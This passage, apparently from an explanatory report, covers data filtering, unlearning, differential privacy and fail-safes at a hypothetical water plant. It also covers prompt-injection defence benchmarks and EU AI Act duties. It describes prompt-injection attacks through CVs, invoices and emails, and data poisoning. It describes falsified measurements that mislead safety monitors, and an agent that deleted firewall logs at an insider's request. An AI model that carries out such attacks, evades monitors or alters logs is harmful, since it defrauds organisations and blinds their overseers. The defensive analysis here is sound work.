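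*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology relevant to weapons, using less harmful knowledge as a stand-in. The filter first searches each document for a list of technical terms and keeps documents with fewer than two of them. This step cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then processes the rest and removes those it classifies as being about the hazardous subject. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document containing two or more of the terms.

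The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. On the standard multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second format in which the model rates each possible answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense, although none of these models was especially capable.

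Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it to restore what the developer removed. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the hazardous subject, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text was enough to undo it quickly, but had no effect on the filtered models.

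This resistance would not stop a well-resourced group. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and running it longer would cost little more. Suitable text might be harder to obtain, since the stand-in datasets and tests alone reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. An agent with a search tool could also find the missing information by itself, though the researchers point out that a person with the same tool could find it too, so the model would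 add less.

Filtering also seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing harmful tendencies. Models trained on data without toxic language have sometimes been easier to manipulate into producing it, perhaps because recognising such language helps a model avoid it.

### What the 2026 experiments changed

Later work found a more precise way to filter but raised doubts about how long the effect lasts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical ability instead, while preserving related knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing words and phrases damaged knowledge of biology less than removing documents did.

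Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the medical performance of a token-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the computing, and that of a document-filtered model with about 1/30.

The team also compared filtering with *unlearning*, further training that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Restoring medical ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Document filtering therefore does not always have the large advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found.

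Filtered models can still learn to refuse questions about the filtered subject, although a common objection to filtering is that a model must know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse such questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the models with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

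*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that fine-tuning on very little text could undo document filtering. The model had about 1 billion parameters, and medicine was again the unwanted subject. After fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, it predicted medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This doesn't directly contradict the figure of 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two papers used different models, subjects and tests. A model may also learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers well before it can answer hard questions about them.

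The paper's own method filters the data and also, after every 50 ordinary training steps, adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. This raised the fine-tuning needed about twentyfold, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens, but that is still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. General text prediction was little affected, though performance on biology fell somewhat.

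*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, which concentrates the unwanted knowledge in one part of the network so that developers can remove it. Like filtering, it would probably not stop a model from using information in the prompt.

### What a model memorises

Private data raise a different problem, because even a single record can matter. A model has *memorised* a passage from its training data if it can reproduce it. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open-weight models from Google, measures memorisation as the share of the model's outputs that match its training data. Gemma 3 memorised much less than earlier models. Approximate matches were about 24 times as common as exact ones, so a test for exact copies alone would miss most of the memorisation. The developers saw no personal information in the memorised outputs, but better-chosen prompts might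 still extract some.

Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. *Deduplication*, which removes repeated copies before training, is therefore an easy first step. It doesn't protect a patient's letter that appears only once, and it may miss a second letter that describes the same illness in different words. It also does little against poisoned data. In the pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested, deduplication did not change how many planted comments remained.

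### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Suppose two datasets, *D* and *D*′, are identical except that one of them includes an extra record. A training method *M*, which involves some randomness, is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ exp(*ε*) × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. The *privacy parameter* *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value is stronger. The second parameter, *δ*, is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

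Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient's record was in the training data, and then studies the finished model. If we ignore *δ*, the table gives the highest probability the attacker could then justifiably assign to the record being included.

| *ε* | Highest justified confidence that the record was used |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

A developer who advertises "differential privacy" without giving *ε* has said very little about how strong the protection is. With *ε* = 8, the formal guarantee still allows an attacker to be nearly certain whether a particular record was in the training data, although actual attacks may be much less accurate than this limit allows.

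The usual method caps the effect of each example on a training step and then adds random noise to the combined update. The noise hides individual records but makes learning less accurate, especially for rare cases. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model that its developers trained this way from the start. They detected no memorisation, but the model was less useful than models trained without the method.

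The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If it covers one document and a patient appears in ten, the effective *ε* can be ten times as large. With *ε* = 1, the bound rises from a factor of 2.7 to about 22,000. Deduplication helps by reducing the number of documents that contain the same details. For the same reason, differential privacy gives no useful guarantee against poisoning. It limits the effect of one document, but if an attacker plants 250, the bound at the same *ε* is a factor of exp(250).

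### Why deleting a record leaves its influence

Suppose a simple model stores only the average age of four patients, who are 50, 60, 70 and 80. The average is 65. If the hospital deletes the oldest patient's record from its database, the model still stores 65, although the average of the remaining three is 60. The hospital has to correct the model separately.

Removing a patient's record from an average takes simple arithmetic. In a neural network, each training example slightly changes many parameters, and every later training step builds on those changes. No single parameter holds the record, and subtracting the record's original effect would not undo its influence on later steps. According to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), the standard remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the record, which is too expensive for modern large language models.

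A hospital with a small model for analysing scans may be able to handle deletion requests by collecting them and retraining the model without the deleted data every few months. It can also prepare for deletions by splitting the training data into ten parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. A deletion then requires retraining only one of the ten, although each model learns from less data and may be less accurate.

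### Tests of unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove information from a trained model at less expense than retraining, but recent tests suggest that it often hides the information instead. Suppose a developer wants to remove the sentence "Anna Berg began treatment for epilepsy in 2019." After unlearning, the model no longer completes the sentence, but it may still answer a question about which medicine she takes. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) reports this kind of failure across three model families and seven standard measures. Models passed the usual test on the removed text but still did well on closely related material, so the measures often overestimated how well unlearning had worked.

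According to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a model that appears to have lost a fact may still reveal it when someone rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role. Fine-tuning can also reverse unlearning. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, an unlearned model's medical ability began to return almost immediately.

Testing unlearning is harder still for models that process images. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many benchmarks have no separate test images, so they can miss a model that fails to recognise a person in the photographs used for unlearning but still recognises them in a new one. Many benchmarks also test facts recently added by fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. When the team used real-world knowledge and new images, existing unlearning methods generalised much less well.

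Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that even a successful test of a model cannot show that data is gone from outside stores or will stay gone after later updates. For example, a hospital's assistant could retrieve Anna Berg's details from an old search index, or a later round of training could use a log that mentions her. The most dependable way to protect such records is to keep them out of training unless the model needs them.

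### What a signature proves

Signatures and hashes solve a narrower problem than data poisoning, though they are sometimes presented as a defence against it. A *digital signature* combines a file's hash, a short code that changes if the file does, with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

Hashes and signed file lists are useful when data could change between approval and training. Some datasets consist of a list of web addresses, and Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker could buy an address on such a list and replace its contents. If the dataset's curator had published a hash of each original page, a developer would notice the replacement. A signed list of all the files would also let the developer notice a missing one.

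A signature cannot show that the data were true or harmless when someone signed them. If an attacker planted a comment on a page before the curator computed its hash, the poisoned page will pass every later check. Similarly, a valid signature on a finished model shows that a download is the version the developer released, but not that it lacks a backdoor. An attacker with a stolen key can also produce valid signatures.

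### Which control for which harm

The table compares the controls. Its last row covers checks outside the training process, because no data control fully prevents any of these harms.

| Control | Poisoning | Hazardous knowledge | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering before training | Helps, but a small number of missed documents may be enough | The best data control, until someone supplies the information in a prompt or by fine-tuning | Removes recognisable details such as phone numbers; misses others |
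| Deduplication | Little effect on varied text | Little effect | Reduces memorisation of repeated text |
| Differential privacy | No useful guarantee against hundreds of documents | Little effect on facts found in many documents | The strongest guarantee for a single record, if *ε* is small |
| Clean post-training | Weakens some effects; backdoors can survive | Can teach refusal, but leaves the knowledge | Does not remove records |
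| Unlearning | No reliable evidence that it removes an unknown backdoor | Fine-tuning can quickly reverse it | Information may return in reply to different questions |
| Retraining without the data | Works if the developer finds enough of the poison | Works as well as the filter | Removes the record's influence on the model |
| Signatures and hashes | Detect changes made after signing | No effect | No effect |
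| Checks on outputs and actions | Can stop harm without finding the poison | Can block answers on a hosted service, but users can remove the checks from a downloaded model | Can block known personal details |

The developer of an open-weight model has the strongest reason to filter hazardous subjects out of the training data, because nobody can recall the model after people have downloaded it. A company deploying an agent usually has no control over what the model learned in pretraining, so it should assume that some poisoned data got through and restrict what the agent can do.

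## How do security controls work together with fail-safes and data governance?

No data control removes every error or poisoned record, so the rest of the system has to limit the harm a bad model can do. Security controls help by keeping intruders away from the data, the model and the fail-safes. They can also block a fail-safe, for example when a lock keeps out someone who needs to close a valve. A hypothetical water treatment plant illustrates both effects.

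### A water plant, layer by layer

The plant adds chlorine to river water to kill germs. Some of the chlorine reacts with organic matter, and the rest, the *residual*, protects the water on its way to people's taps. On an ordinary day the water uses up 1.2 milligrams per litre (mg/L) of chlorine, so a dose of 2.0 mg/L leaves a residual of 0.8 mg/L. Too little chlorine lets germs survive and too much makes the water unfit to drink, so switching off the chlorine pump does not put the plant in a safe state. A model recommends a dose every hour. The design follows CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, but the numbers and equipment are invented.

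*Network segmentation* divides a network into parts and allows only listed connections between them, so that malware from an email opened in the office cannot reach the pumps. CISA describes these parts with the Purdue model, which runs from sensors and pumps at level 0, through controllers and supervisory systems, to business computers at levels 4 and 5. Predictive AI models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. The dosing model is predictive, but it can run on the business network because its hourly recommendations are not urgent.

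**Outbound-only data.** Sensor readings leave the control network through a device that physically cannot carry anything back. CISA prefers designs that push data out because the AI system then gives an attacker no lasting route into the plant. The AI system's recommendation cannot return through that device, so an operator reads it on a separate screen and types the dose into the control system. This would not work for a model that adjusted a pump every second. CISA advises limiting such direct control unless a person is involved.

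**Hard limits.** An operator who types in 24 sensible recommendations a day may stop checking them. A small independent controller with its own flow meter and chlorine analyser therefore sits between the control system and the chlorine pump, as in a Simplex design. It blocks any dose outside 1.5 to 3.0 mg/L. If the chlorine residual stays below 0.2 or above 2.5 mg/L for ten minutes, the controller closes the plant's outlet valve. The water takes another 30 minutes to flow from the analyser to the valve, so none of the bad water leaves the plant. The town then draws on a reservoir that holds eight hours' supply.

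Before the plant had the model, its conventional control software set the dose from the water flow and corrected it using the measured residual. That software stays installed, and an operator can return to it with one button. CISA also asks operators to update their existing safety procedures and incident plans with the new ways an AI system can fail and the steps for bypassing it.

**The language model makes no safety decisions.** The plant uses a language model to summarise each shift. The engineers give it no influence on the dose, the limits or the reopening of the valve, following CISA's advice to keep such models out of safety decisions. A summary that left out an alarm could still mislead the next shift, so the list of alarms comes straight from the controller.

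**Least privilege.** Each person and program gets only the access that its task needs, for as long as it needs it.

| Account | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing model | Read exported data; display a recommendation | Reach the control network |
| Training program | Read approved data; produce a candidate model | Put a model into service |
| Operator | Set a dose within the limits; return to conventional control | Change the limits or the logs |
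| Safety engineer | Change the limits, at the controller, using a physical key | Change the model or its training data |

The plant digitally signs the data it sends out, and the model's supplier signs each new version of the model. The plant's computer loads a version only if the supplier has signed it and a named engineer has approved it.

Records go to a separate server that accepts new entries but no changes, so the AI cannot alter them. CISA wants logs to identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell a recommendation from an operator's decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe what can happen when an AI can alter logs. In their example, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider with no authority over the firewall logs asks the agent to apply a patch and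 clean up those logs, and it does both.

### Three events at the plant

| Event | Prevention | Detection | Limit on the harm | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chlorine sensor reads 0.4 mg/L too low | Cleaning and calibration | Comparison with the controller's analyser; a daily hand test | Dose limits | Both instruments may fail in the same way |
| Someone tampers with a training update | Signature check, if the tampering came after signing | Tests on past data, with storms reported separately | Closure of the outlet valve | Eight hours to restore safe dosing |
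| A thief uses an operator's password | Segmentation; a second login check | Logs of unusual doses or working hours | Limits that operators cannot change | The thief can force a shutdown |

Security controls do almost nothing about the faulty sensor. Its readings pass the signature check because they do come from the sensor unaltered. The model recommends more chlorine until the reading returns to 0.8 mg/L, by which time the dose is 2.4 mg/L and the true residual is 1.2 mg/L. Both are within the limits, so only a comparison with another instrument reveals the error. Switching to conventional control would not help, because the old software corrects its dose using the same sensor. The fallback needs a mode that ignores the sensor and sets the dose from the flow alone.

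The tampered update is harder to catch. Suppose an intruder at the supplier changes the laboratory records from storms, so that the model learns to recommend 1.5 mg/L when the river is muddy. Muddy water uses up 1.8 mg/L, so that dose would leave no residual. The water needs 2.6 mg/L. If the intruder made the change before the supplier signed the model, the signature is still valid.

CISA recommends testing a system away from the live plant first, and the engineers do this by running the new model on last year's data. The river was muddy for 80 of the year's 8,760 hours. An error of 1.1 mg/L in those hours adds 0.01 mg/L to the average error, too little for anyone to notice. The storm results would be alarming if they were reported separately.

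If the model passes the security checks and no operator questions the dose, the hard limits do not block it, because 1.5 mg/L is a permitted dose. The controller's analyser finds no residual, and the outlet valve closes ten minutes later. Staff then restore the previous model or switch to conventional dosing. The engineers could make the minimum dose depend on how muddy the water is, but the controller would then need another sensor and more software, which would make it harder to verify.

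If operator accounts work only on control-room computers, the stolen password is useless from outside, but a dishonest contractor inside the building could still use it. Conventional control doesn't prevent this, because the contractor can operate that too. The contractor can hold the dose at 3.0 mg/L, which on an ordinary day leaves a residual of 1.8 mg/L, high but below the level that closes the valve. Once staff notice, they can stop this by revoking the account. The contractor can also wait for a storm, set the dose to 1.5 mg/L and let the fail-safe shut down the plant.

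### Where safety and security conflict

If the electric lock on the plant's chlorine store is fail-safe, an intruder can open it by cutting the power. If it is fail-secure, a power cut could trap staff during a leak. Builders often avoid this choice by fitting a mechanical bar that always opens the door from the inside, while the outside stays locked and rescuers need a key. Control-room computers pose the same problem when the login server fails, because locking the screens keeps out operators as well as intruders. The plant could keep an emergency account that sets off an alarm when used and allows only a return to conventional dosing.

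The fail-safe may be the easiest tool for an attacker who wants to cause an outage. Falsifying one analyser's readings for ten minutes is enough to close the outlet valve. The plant could require two of three analysers to agree before it shuts down, but an attacker who controlled two of them could then hide a real danger. A larger reservoir would help without making the monitor less sensitive, because staff would have more time to find the cause before the town ran out of water.

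Detailed logs help investigators, but they also help attackers who steal them. CISA lists network diagrams and safety documents among the data most valuable to attackers, and warns that someone could use centrally stored operating data to plan a more targeted attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say agents' logs are often so long and repetitive that it is hard to find useful signals in them. The plant could keep doses, decisions and identities for years and delete the full text of conversations after 90 days, but it would then lack that text if it discovered an intrusion four months after it happened.

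Installing a security patch quickly can mean running safety equipment that has not been retested. Suppose the supplier of the independent controller announces a security flaw, and retesting the controller with the patch takes six weeks. If the plant installs the patch at once, it relies on an untested version of the controller, but if it waits, it leaves a known flaw open. Segmentation makes waiting less dangerous because an attacker has no easy route to the controller. The plant can still patch its office computers the same day. CISA suggests that simulated controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects do not need modelling.

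Similar conflicts occur in software agents. Willison (2026) discusses an attack on a coding agent. A classifier, a program that allowed or blocked the agent's commands, let the agent start a malicious program. When the agent detected the compromise and tried to stop the program, the classifier blocked the command. Willison and the researcher who reported the attack both think unattended agents should run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no stored passwords. A person can shut down a sandbox from outside, regardless of what the classifier allows.

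### When someone falsifies the monitor's readings

The water plant's last defence is a monitor that relies on measurements, which an attacker may be able to falsify. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) considers an attacker who can falsify up to *q* measurements and a monitor that has no information about which ones. It proves that a monitor that leaves the learned controller alone in ordinary conditions can guarantee safety only if, after removing any 2*q* of the measurements, the rest are still enough to tell safe from unsafe states over time.

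Identical analysers show why the number doubles. If two disagree, a third is needed to identify the false one, and five are needed to tolerate two false ones. The instruments in a real plant measure different things that are linked by the physics of the process, so engineers have to calculate the number instead of counting votes.

The requirement is easier to meet if the attacker cannot tamper with some of the instruments. If those instruments are enough by themselves to distinguish safe from unsafe conditions, the monitor still works when every other measurement is false. Al-Eryani tested this on a simulated mobile phone network with six cells, where a learned controller balanced the load. Attackers could falsify six measurements derived from people's phones but not the counters inside the base stations. The monitor could tolerate one false measurement with two trusted counters, and all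 six with three. At the water plant, the analyser and flow meter wired directly to the independent controller should therefore be enough to judge the water without any reading from the control network.

If the trusted measurements are insufficient, the monitor can work out every state that could explain the readings and switch to the fallback if any of them is dangerous. In one simulated attack, where a load above 1 was unsafe, a monitor that relied on the explanation the attacker wanted never intervened, and the load reached 52.9. One that checked every possible state kept the load below 0.6. However, this approach lets the attacker trigger the fallback at will, causing an outage instead of a safety failure. Even with good measurements, an attacker who can actually push the system to the switching point can force the switch.

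Authentic measurements can also be misleading. If someone drips chlorinated water into the analyser's sample tube, the analyser accurately measures the wrong water and signs the reading. A guard or a locked cabinet might prevent this.

The exact result assumes that measurements are noise-free, that linear equations describe the system well, and that the attacker always falsifies the same measurements and cannot alter the base stations. If there is noise but it stays within known bounds, a cautious monitor still detects every danger, but it will interrupt needlessly unless the measurements separate safe from unsafe states clearly enough. The figures of three counters and six measurements come from one small simulated network, so a water company would have to calculate its own.

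Al-Eryani also tested a monitor that scored five AI agents by how well their reports matched. The agents accurately reported what their falsified readings implied, so their reports agreed. As a result, the monitor gave no agent a very low score while the network became overloaded. It did catch an agent that was simply wrong. A monitor that reads only the agents' messages has no trusted measurement to compare them with, so it cannot protect against an attacker who can deceive all the agents consistently.

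### The confused deputy in the purchasing office

An office agent can spend money and disclose secrets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save effort, the organisation gives it broad access to the financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments through it without triggering an alert. In the logs, this activity looks like a trusted agent's usual work, which delays discovery.

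Security specialists call the agent in this example a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. The agent already had access, so the attacker did not need the finance director's password.

An attacker may not need to take over a tool. In *prompt injection*, a language model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. An applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve them for interview, or a supplier might add a line to an invoice telling the agent to pay a different account. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Programmers can stop SQL injection by marking which part of a request is a command and which is data, so that the database never confuses them. A language model has no such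 separation, since it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and calls language models "inherently confusable". Blocking known phrases works poorly because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. It is better to assume an attacker might gain control of the agent's tools, and to limit what those tools can do. One simple rule is that when a model reads text from someone, its access should drop to what that person would have. An agent reading a supplier's email could then submit an invoice but not approve it. Monitoring can also help, because attackers often need several attempts, and failed tool calls may reveal the early ones.

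### Separating what the agent reads from what it can do

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. An agent should have at most two of the following three properties in one session:

- It reads content from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's email. A spam message contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to the real inbox, or have a person approve each message to a new recipient. If a task needs all three properties, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check.

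The purchasing office could divide the work among three programs. The first uses a language model to read invoices and fill in a form with the supplier number, order number and amount. It can't see contracts or send anything. The second, which is ordinary software, compares the form with the purchase order and takes the bank account from the supplier register. The third then pays matching invoices of up to $5,000 and sends larger ones to a person.

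An instruction hidden in an invoice can now make the reader fill in the form wrongly, but it can't choose the bank account. If the false amount differs from the order, the checker rejects the invoice. The attacker can still cause delays by triggering many rejections, much as the thief at the water plant could force a shutdown. The form must also have no space for free text. If the reader could pass a note to another language model that makes payments, the note could contain the hidden instruction, and the separation would achieve very little.

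Human approval is a weak point in this design because people may approve requests without reading them, as Meta acknowledges. The rule also doesn't prevent mistakes an agent makes without being attacked, or remove the need for least privilege. A payment program that never reads untrusted text can still do great damage if it has access to every account in the company.

### How much work the defences prevent

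Agents are still vulnerable to prompt injection without extra protection. In *INFUSE* (2026), it compromised the agent in 19.6% of attempts on average, but rates vary greatly with the task. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), agents that managed computer networks chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks. Defences that changed only the prompt reduced this to between 18% and 26%, and a second pass by a language model reduced it to 10%.

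In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on five models, measuring both the protection they gave and the work lost by using them. The tests used 90 invented cases in office work, software maintenance and online sales. The attacks changed a detail of the agent's existing task rather than giving it a new one. In one case, the order record showed that a buyer was owed a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contained a false rule that raised it to $1,074.99. The table gives averages across the models, with completed tasks measured when there was no attack.

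| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, isolation only | Removes suspicious instructions from outside text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks actions against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
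| ARGUS | Requires evidence for each action that changes something | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | Limits which tools the agent may use, and how | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent hardly reduced these attacks because the agent used the right tool with the wrong value. Resolving the dispute required a refund, so a rule that permitted refunds also permitted the inflated one. DRIFT's isolation worked well against attacks that stated a new goal, of which 2.4% succeeded, but 12.1% of attacks that made a false statement succeeded. A false statement such as "The authorised refund is $1,074.99" looks like ordinary information. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it, as the purchasing office does when it takes bank accounts from the supplier register.

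CaMeL does this most strictly. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. Another reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a hidden instruction can change a value but not the program, and the system labels each value with its source and who may read it. Rules based on these labels determine where the value may go. The labels and rules matter as much as the separation. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), separating the two models without these rules cut the attack success rate only from 49.1% to 25.0%. Strict tracking of values cut it to zero, though complete rules are much harder to write for real workplaces.

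Researchers disagree about how much useful work CaMeL prevents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports a comparatively modest loss on AgentDojo, an older set of tests, and predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' cases often depend on details the agent finds while working, and their rules for CaMeL required values such as amounts to come from trusted fields. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also found a large loss with GPT-4o mini, an older model. CaMeL reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 45% to 5%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 70% to 32.5%. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspicious text, 12.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 75% of tasks.

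The best choice depends on what a successful attack would cost. Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices a year, 20 of them contain an attack, and the rates in the table apply. CaMeL would leave 8,470 more invoices unfinished than DRIFT's isolation, and would stop about one more attack. If a person can finish an invoice for $5, the extra work costs about $42,000. CaMeL is worth using only if a successful attack costs more than about $40,000. An attack probably wouldn't cost that much for ordinary invoices, but it might for changes to suppliers' bank details.

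The measured rates may be too favourable because most tests use a fixed list of attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a language model revise its attacks after seeing which ones succeeded, and found that fixed tests often greatly overstate the protection. Agents were most vulnerable when the user's request was vague. An agent told to do whatever an email asks has no independent basis for refusing an instruction hidden in it, whereas an agent told to "pay invoice 4471 if it matches the order" leaves an attacker much less to influence.

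## What do laws and standards require?

Few laws now in force specifically require AI systems to have the protections described so far. The European Union's AI Act will require several of them for *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes many uses in medicine, recruitment and water supply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. In the United States, Congress has not passed any of the bills that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models. Rules for automated trading are older and much more specific.

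### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act puts most duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer*, such as a hospital that uses the system, has fewer. A large provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 10 requires the provider to manage how it collects, labels and cleans its data, know where the data came from, examine them for harmful biases and identify gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also suit the setting where people will use the system, so a provider that offers its model for a new type of scanner would need data that represent that scanner. The Act sets no numerical limits, so the provider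 would have to choose and defend figures such as the hospital's minimum kappa of 0.70 and its 400 test scans.

Finding a bias can require sensitive data. Nobody could have discovered the bias in the health algorithm that predicted cost without data on patients' race. Providers of high-risk systems already had a narrow permission to use such data. The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends it to deployers and to other AI systems. Providers and deployers may use the data only if it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must delete it when they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deleting the data protects patients, but it also makes the test harder to repeat a year later.

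Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard or override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state", so far as this is appropriate and proportionate. The Act does not define a safe state. At the water plant, a button that returned control to the conventional software would fit the wording better than one that switched off the chlorine pump. It is less clear what the wording would require when someone stops an agent whose payment is already in a queue.

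Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as one way to achieve this resilience. *Recital 75 Resilience of high-risk AI systems*, on ai-act-law.eu, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries. The recital gives this as an example, and recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

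| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | Suitable, representative datasets; checks for bias and gaps | Numerical limits for quality and sample size |
| Stopping (Article 14) | A way for a person to halt the system in a safe state, where appropriate | What the safe state is |
| Faults (Article 15) | As much resilience as possible | Whether to use a backup, an automatic fail-safe or another method |
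| Attacks (Article 15) | Security suited to the risks, including measures against data poisoning where appropriate | Which measures to use |

The Act therefore requires a stop that a person can use and leaves the automatic one optional. For fast systems the reverse seems better, because a person may not react in time. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and a car may have less than one second to brake. Article 9 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to reduce the risks they identify through design, as far as is technically feasible. The provider of a fast-moving machine would therefore find it hard to argue that a manual stop was enough.

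### Which systems, and from when

Which of the two dates applies depends on why a system counts as high-risk. From 2 December 2027 the duties apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, border control and safety components in the supply of water or electricity. From 2 August 2028 they apply to AI that is itself a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to the amendment, they were delayed because standards were late and some countries were slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

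The table applies these rules to examples from earlier sections. Some of the classifications depend on details that a regulator would have to examine.

| System | Probable category | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model that marks findings on medical scans | Medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Model that recommends a chlorine dose | Safety component in water supply (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
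| Model that screens applicants' CVs | Recruitment (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component of an industrial robot | Machinery | Through separate machinery rules, by 2 August 2028 |
| Robotaxi | Vehicle | When EU vehicle law adopts equivalent requirements |
| Agent that pays invoices | Probably not high-risk | These duties do not apply |

Under the amendment, a system whose failure would endanger health is a safety component, whatever the supplier calls it, while systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation are excluded. The chlorine model probably counts as a safety component, because a wrong dose could make people ill. The supplier might argue that the plant's independent controller would close the outlet valve before anyone drank the water. The amendment does not settle whether a good fail-safe can take a model out of the high-risk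 category.

Many older systems will be exempt from the duties for years. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A scan-reading model first sold in July 2028 could stay on the market unchanged. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, which could discourage providers from making major improvements to weak models. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

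### How a standard becomes evidence of compliance

Requirements such as "sufficiently representative" and "as resilient as possible" are hard to test, so the EU relies on technical standards to specify the details. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. National standards bodies comment on a draft during the enquiry stage and later vote on the final text. A standard counts as *harmonised* here once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that regulators assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not.

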